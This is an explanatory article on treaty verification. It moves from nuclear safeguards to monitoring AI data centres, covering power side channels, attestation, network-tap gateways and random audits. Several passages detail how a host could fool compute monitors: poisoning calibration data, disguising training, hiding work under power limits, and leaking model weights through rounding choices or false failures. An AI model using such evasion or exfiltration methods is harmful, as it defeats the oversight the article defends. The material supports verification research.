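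Local storage, like the seven-day buffers at seismic stations, makes most network failures harmless. The records still arrive, so the inspector does not need to know who or what cut the line. One battery-powered IAEA neutron monitor can collect data for more than eight weeks without servicing. Storage does not help if the sensor itself has failed or if the host withholds the recordings.

A second sensor covers that case. Suppose the 1,000 sensors stand in 500 pairs, and every repair takes three days. One of the two sensors in a pair fails about twice a year, and the chance that the other fails before the repair is finished is 3/365. The expected number of times a year that both are out of action is

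500 × 2 × 3/365 = 8.2.

The inspector then has about eight gaps a year to investigate instead of 1,000. This assumes the two sensors fail independently, so they should not share a power supply, a cable or, ideally, a design. If one switch controls both, the host can turn them off together.

### When a gap counts as a breach

The longest acceptable repair time depends on what the host could do while data are missing. Three to four weeks might be tolerable for a centrifuge workshop that produces parts slowly, but it would be far too long at the door of a storage facility where a crane can remove a container in an hour. No repair crew could arrive quickly enough, so the inspector also needs seals on the containers and the right to measure the contents again after any gap.

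An agreement could avoid most arguments about causes by basing the breach on what the host does after a failure:

| Situation | Response | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails, and the stored records arrive later | Check the signatures and numbering | No |
| A sensor fails while its partner keeps working | Repair it within the agreed time | No |
| Both sensors fail, and the host stops work and admits inspectors | Repair them and measure the material again | No, unless something is missing |
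| The host continues work without sensors, or refuses a repair after the deadline | Refer the case to the treaty's governing body | Yes, whatever caused the failure |

The IAEA asked for something similar at Karaj, where it said its cameras had to be working again before production resumed. On 26 September 2021 Iran refused to let inspectors into the workshop, so they could neither install cameras nor confirm that the machines were idle. Under the rule in the table, that refusal would have mattered more than the missing recording, because the refusal is undisputed.

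Iran would have objected that this monitoring was voluntary and that it had just been attacked. An agreement can deal with the first objection by making the sensors an obligation that neither side may end alone. The second is harder to deal with, because a deadline that ignores a war could force a host to admit inspectors to a site under threat of bombing, while an exception for threats would let a host claim to be threatened whenever it suited. A reasonable compromise might be to suspend the deadline but still require the host to stop work and account for the material, although a state under attack may have good reasons to move its material without saying where.

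### False accusation and tolerated cheating

An inspector can also look for a host whose sensors fail too often. Suppose the 1,000 sensors are spread over 100 sites, so an honest site averages ten failures a year. A dishonest host adds five deliberate ones. The inspector investigates any site that reaches a fixed number of failures in a year.

| Failures that trigger an investigation | Honest sites investigated each year | Chance of investigating the dishonest host |
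|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21 | 78% |
| 16 | 5 | 42% |
| 20 | One every three years | 8% |

Lowering the threshold catches more cheating but puts more honest hosts under suspicion. With a threshold of 16 and one dishonest host among the 100, only about 8 percent of the sites investigated would have a dishonest host. Crossing the threshold is therefore a good reason to visit a site but a very poor reason to accuse its host.

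The timing of failures gives a much better test than their number. If a site moves fuel during 5 percent of the year, only about one in twenty random failures should happen while fuel is moving. An honest site would have four or more such failures in a year about once in 570 years, and across the whole network this would happen at one site about every six years. A host that used all five of its deliberate failures to hide fuel movements would reach that threshold every time. Cranes sometimes catch cables while moving fuel, so the inspector would still have to look at the damage. A host that needs only one gap would pass both tests, so the only real check would be to measure the material again.

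Inspectors can also report that they cannot verify compliance, without alleging that material was diverted. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, the IAEA's board found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material in Iran. It declared Iran in breach for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities, which did not require proof that any material had gone into a weapon. Reporting that diversion cannot be ruled out lowers the risk of a false accusation, but it sets no limit on how long the uncertainty may last. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, and by November 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's for 17 months.

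## Applying these methods to AI data centres

If a camera fails at a nuclear store, inspectors can remeasure the uranium. They can't check past computation this way, because chips that trained an AI model last month look no different from chips that stood idle. An agreement on AI would therefore depend on sensor records made while the chips were working.

No government has yet accepted such sensors in its AI data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers rules that states might want to check, such as a requirement to test powerful models before deploying them widely. The paper covers computing work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. An inspector would have to confirm that the declared work ran as described and that the same chips did nothing else.

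Finding data centres that the host never declared is a separate problem, and sensors help less with it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that load but could not tell it from other industrial uses, and the operator could avoid drawing on the company's supply by generating its own power.

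### What the sensors would record

| Sensor | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter or current probe | Electricity drawn by a chip, a rack or the building | Extra work that uses little energy |
| Network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable | The data, or hashes of the data | Work whose results never cross that cable |
| Camera | Who enters, which cabinets they open and which cables they move | Anything out of view or inside a chip |
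| Seal or enclosure | Whether anybody has opened a server | Functions that somebody added before the sealing |

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, published a draft treaty that includes tamper-proof cameras among the ways to monitor declared chips. A rack looks the same whatever its chips are computing, so cameras would mainly protect the other sensors.

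Data centres produce far more data than nuclear sites. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 AI chips could send out 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second. With about 200 bytes of packaging around each token, that makes 40 gigabytes a second, or about 80 million times the raw output of a three-channel seismic station. The estimate is deliberately high, but even a thousandth of that volume would be far too much for analysts to read.

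The traffic is also secret, unlike the CTBTO's seismic data, which all member states can read. It contains customers' questions and may contain the model's weights, which are expensive to produce and would let a thief run the model on other chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, an undated working paper for MIRI, would therefore keep all copies of confidential data, even encrypted ones, inside the host's building.

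Equipment also changes faster. Figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model suggest one unexpected interruption per 50,000 hours of chip operation, or about 96 a day among 200,000 chips. If only one in ten required opening a server, technicians would have to break the seals on about ten servers a day. An inspector that investigated each broken seal as a possible attack could not keep up.

### What power readings reveal

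A chip can report its own power use, but the host's software reads those figures and could replay old ones while a secret job runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* instead proposes analogue sensors outside the chips, which would log power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The inspector would look for declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that draw more power than the jobs need, or a signal whose detailed pattern does not fit the declaration. In 2025 suitable sensors and good models of normal power use were still open research problems, but researchers have since tested parts of the idea.

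Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model to answer users) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not used to train it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the current when the chip updated the model's weights. When the researchers hid small updates among long stretches of inference, the classifier detected 48 to 88 percent of the attempts. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The researchers' four methods of disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent.

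That classifier learned from examples of training, and a host might invent a disguise that the examples don't cover. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a monitor from recordings of permitted work alone and had it flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate that would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour from probes on 100,000 chips. The chip was idle for most of that time, so the rate for busy chips is still very uncertain.

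The host can attack this method through the recording of permitted work, because its own chips have to produce it. The monitor sets its alarm threshold at a level that 5 percent of a calibration recording exceeds. If the host secretly trains a model for 5 percent of that recording, the threshold rises to the level of training. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to 340 clean ones, so that training made up

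18 / 358 = 5.03 percent

of the total. Those 90 seconds were enough to make the monitor miss the best-disguised training run completely, without any extra false alarms to warn the inspector. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of it. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips do during the recording, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. The experiment used one small model on one chip, and its disguises did not adapt to the monitor.

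Power readings are weaker evidence of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a host could hide from a perfect meter. Their method relies on the fact that the energy for a multiplication depends on the numbers involved. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the cheapest hidden operation cost 0.51. Suppose the declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine's capacity and happens to use cheap numbers. The inspector has to allow for expensive ones, so the host can spend the difference on hidden work equal to

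0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 0.90

of the machine's capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's background power adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler 8-bit format that runs twice as fast.

Perhaps no real program can combine all these advantages, but in a test, a cheating run hid 41% of the machine's capacity while drawing the same energy as an honest run. The limit on hidden capacity falls to 5.9% if the inspector can re-run the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and can assume that hidden work resembles one of two AI calculations that the researchers measured. But nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed of a chip that the host controls.

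A single meter for a whole building would be much easier to guard than 100,000 probes. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this rhythm to detect them. In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. In small-scale training, the same disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. These figures are encouraging, but the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre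 to confirm them.

### Trusting a protected device

A more direct approach is to have a device beside or inside the AI chip report what the chip runs. Some chips already have the basic features. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting unapproved system software, and attestation lets it sign a statement about what it has run, for example that a particular model came from particular code and data. The inspector can check the signature without seeing the code or data.

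A three-part series of reports in 2025 proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, in which a separate processor would do this job. It would check the AI chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both chips from tampering. Earlier versions of the proposal emphasised locking, which would stop the chips from running forbidden work. A lock would work even in a secret data centre, where inspectors wouldn't know to install an external sensor. But it would let somebody switch off another country's computers, so some designs require several parties to approve any such action.

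This approach offers the most detailed view of what chips are doing, but it needs the same protected keys, enclosures and hardware inspection as a treaty camera. Inspection cannot rule out a well-made alteration to a complex chip. Commercial security features also have a poor record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for protecting data and establishing trust in hardware. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

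Enclosures also have to be far more reliable in a large data centre than on a single camera. If each one erased its key by accident once in ten years, 100,000 enclosures would produce about 27 false erasures a day. Each would stop a server from signing until both sides had inspected it and installed a new key, and repairs would require the same joint procedure. Enclosing whole racks would reduce the number of keys and false erasures, but every repair would then interrupt monitoring of more chips.

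Cankaya doubts that two rival states will ever trust the same complex chip and recommends giving the goal of a mutually trusted chip much lower priority. This seems right for chips already in use. The protected device makes more sense for future AI chips, if both sides can take part in the design and watch the manufacturing.

### A gateway that both sides can check

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues described in April 2026 monitors the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world, not the AI chips. A hidden job is of little use to the host if its results cannot leave the data centre. The inspector therefore records a fingerprint of everything that crosses those cables and can later ask the host to explain any part of it. The design builds on the "digital perimeters" proposed in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

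As in Simmons's chain of signing units, each side relies on equipment it trusts. Outgoing data pass through the gateway as follows:

1. A filter overwrites parts of each packet's header that the host could otherwise choose freely, such as port numbers. It uses random numbers that the host and the inspector generate together.
2. The filter holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
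3. The inspector's device computes a hash of each group of packets and sends only the hashes down a separate optical fibre.
4. An optical splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy of the same light signal. The host computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them.
5. A relay controlled by the host receives the hashes, turns them into electrical signals and sends them out again as new light at regular times.
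6. A second splitter shows the relay's output to the inspector's device, which checks that the relay has changed nothing.
7. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived. The host also keeps the original data.

Steps 1 and 2 protect the inspector. A computer opening a connection can often choose its port number, and choosing 5000 or 5001 sends one hidden bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. To choose a random number together, each side first commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, so neither side can control the result. The two sides can prepare these numbers in bulk so that the traffic doesn't have to wait for them.

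Steps 4 and 5 protect the host. Unlike most signatures, a hash has only one correct value, so the host can recompute every bit the inspector's device sends. The device might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light, but the relay passes on only the bits.

The splitter is simple enough for both sides to inspect. The most basic kind is two glass fibres melted together so that light from one enters the other. It contains no software or transistors, and an examiner can look at the joint under a microscope. The receivers at each end contain complex chips, but each side can supply its own.

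The inspector could test guesses at the data behind a hash, as with a committed reading or a serial number. A typical model chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so a hash that covered a single token in a predictable package would not conceal it. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could test 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens were plausible at each point in a sentence, the chip could guess nearly seven tokens in a row. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each package or hashing about 100 packets together.

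A network tap captures only the traffic that passes through its cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that taps on the links between racks miss traffic inside each rack. Taps deeper in the data centre would reveal more about how the chips work together, but they would have to handle much more data and might slow the chips down.

### Checking a random sample

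The inspector learns little from the hashes until it challenges some of them. In Cankaya's working paper, the host answers a challenge by sending the original data to three isolated computers in its own building, supplied by the host, the inspector and a third party. The computers check that the data match the hash, then rerun the declared job and check that it gives the same output. They release a result only if all three agree. The group works as an information barrier because, by default, the inspector learns only whether the record passed.

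Re-running a large model requires powerful AI chips, which perhaps neither side fully trusts. A small, simple computer can supervise such a chip by giving it the inputs but not the output that the host declared, so that a rigged chip has to do the calculation instead of copying the answer. The small computer then compares the chip's result with the declared output.

The inspector doesn't need to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

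1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For 0.1 percent misreporting and 3,200 checks, this gives

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ = 0.96,

or 96 percent. The total number of records doesn't matter, so 3,200 checks work as well on a trillion records as on a million. Finding 1 percent misreporting with the same probability takes about 320 checks, and finding 0.01 percent takes about 32,000.

A host may not need to falsify as much as 0.1 percent of its records. By the high estimate above, 100,000 chips would send out about 1,260 petabytes in a year, and a stolen or secretly trained model of one terabyte would make up less than a millionth of that. If the host sent the model out disguised as ordinary answers, 3,200 checks spread over the year would have only about a 0.25 percent chance of finding any of it. If the host sent the whole model in one day and all 3,200 checks fell on that day's records, the chance would be about 60 percent.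 The inspector therefore has to decide how small a theft it needs to catch before choosing how many checks to make. The 96 percent figure is more reassuring for hidden work that would take up a steady share of the records.

### Hidden messages in a model's answers

Re-running a job may not give exactly the same output, because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips make billions of such additions, and they may use a different order when they process more requests at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this rounding difference can change which one the model writes.

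An inspector that accepts either token gives the host a choice, and the host can use that choice to send a message, much as it could with several valid signatures. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token with the best checks that tolerate such differences. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

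enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that every chip is busy and that the host controls all the answers. Even so, it is by far the largest leak left in the design.

The remedy is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. The host would record the type of chip, the software version, how it divided the work among the chips and how many requests it processed together. The inspector's computers could then add the numbers in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a four-billion-parameter model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that gives identical results regardless of how many requests the chips handle together. If this works for every model in a large data centre, the host will have only one acceptable answer to each question instead of a choice of several.

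Other leaks are much smaller. The host could pretend that a chip had failed partway through an answer and use the stopping point to encode a number. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each false failure could carry about 13 bits. At the normal rate of 96 failures a day, the host could send just over 1,000 bits a day, and sending a one-terabyte model would take about 20 million years. But a thousand bits could hold a short password or a yes-or-no answer from a secret job, so the leak's importance depends on what the host wants to learn.

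### Guards, alarms and mismatches

The gateway can monitor only the cables that pass through it. A hidden radio, a signal on the power line or a technician with a disk in a pocket would bypass it. The inspector also has to prevent these transfers in a warehouse-sized building that is on the host's territory and that the host's staff enter every day.

Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite. Guards, cameras or other sensors would continuously watch who enters, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps and the area around the building. Other sensors would detect suspicious radio signals and sounds. Inspectors would occasionally examine a random sample of the splitters and cables. Seals and unclonable objects would add protection, but the system would not rely on them alone. The gateway removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but it requires people whom both sides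 will admit and neither can bribe. Past treaties have managed this, but at sites where far fewer people and machines came and went.

Blocking every possible signal would be unrealistic, so Cankaya aims to keep hidden transmissions below about a thousand bits a second by filtering the power lines and jamming radio signals. At that rate, one terabyte would take about 250 years to leak, which is slow enough to keep a large model inside. The room where the computers re-run jobs needs much stricter protection because it contains the inspector's programmable equipment beside the host's secrets, and leaking even a few bits there could matter.

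The gateway also does not stop the chips from doing hidden work. A host could train a forbidden model and keep it in memory until someone could carry it out of the data centre. To prevent this, the inspector could occasionally have the chips fill all their memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces. A chip that had kept some space for a hidden model would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, so its answers would arrive late. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. No one has yet shown that the timing test can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

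Alarms are another unsolved problem. Suppose the host's relay replaces a hash and the inspector's device detects the change. The device is in the host's building and can report the change only through the same relay. A separate alarm line would need protection from the host, and the host would worry that the line could carry secrets. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open questions. The device could sign a summary of its hashes at fixed times, so that a missing or invalid signature served as the alarm, but this would again require a protected key and unique signatures.

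Even a clear mismatch may have an innocent cause. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, a technician can record the wrong software version, or the checking program can contain a mistake. If one honest record in 10,000 failed to reproduce, 3,200 checks would turn up at least one mismatch about 27 percent of the time without any cheating. The formula for random checks assumes that a single failure proves misreporting, so before using a mismatch as evidence, the inspector needs to know the honest failure rate, which nobody has measured in a working data centre.

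Cankaya argues that occasional checks are a strong deterrent because a host that wants to stay in the agreement cannot risk being caught even once. This deterrent works only if the two sides can tell cheating from a fault. The working paper calls for an agreed procedure in which the host reveals more and more information until the cause is clear, but it does not specify the details. Missing data are easier to judge, because a host that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the challenge whatever the cause.

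### Costs and prototypes

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year's outgoing data for 100,000 chips would take 45,000 hard disks of 28 terabytes each. At €500 a disk, that comes to €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. Compressing the data and removing the repetitive packaging could greatly reduce the storage needed. The estimate excludes backup copies, the computers that re-run jobs, the guards and the time that chips lose to memory tests. The guards may well be the largest expense, since they have to be there day and night for as long as the agreement lasts.

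The gateway exists only as a design and a simulation. The simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 million bits a second, while the full data centre would need about 320 billion. Other engineers have built filters that work at 100 billion bits a second, and stock exchanges already use network taps to record trades, so the speed looks achievable with several devices working in parallel. The combination of splitters, relays and cross-checks has not been tested against skilled attackers. Cankaya also lists some basic engineering questions as open, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

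The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200s, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Computers in the pilot will re-run the recorded jobs. Amodo also hosts the H200 hardware that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used for their current measurements, so tests on other hardware would be a useful check on their results.

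MIRI has tested a simpler restriction that needs no record of the traffic. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run a trained model (inference), so a strict limit on the connections between them could block training while allowing inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference, and mentions a 2026 Amodo prototype that applies them to small groups of chips. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody added cables to get around the limit.
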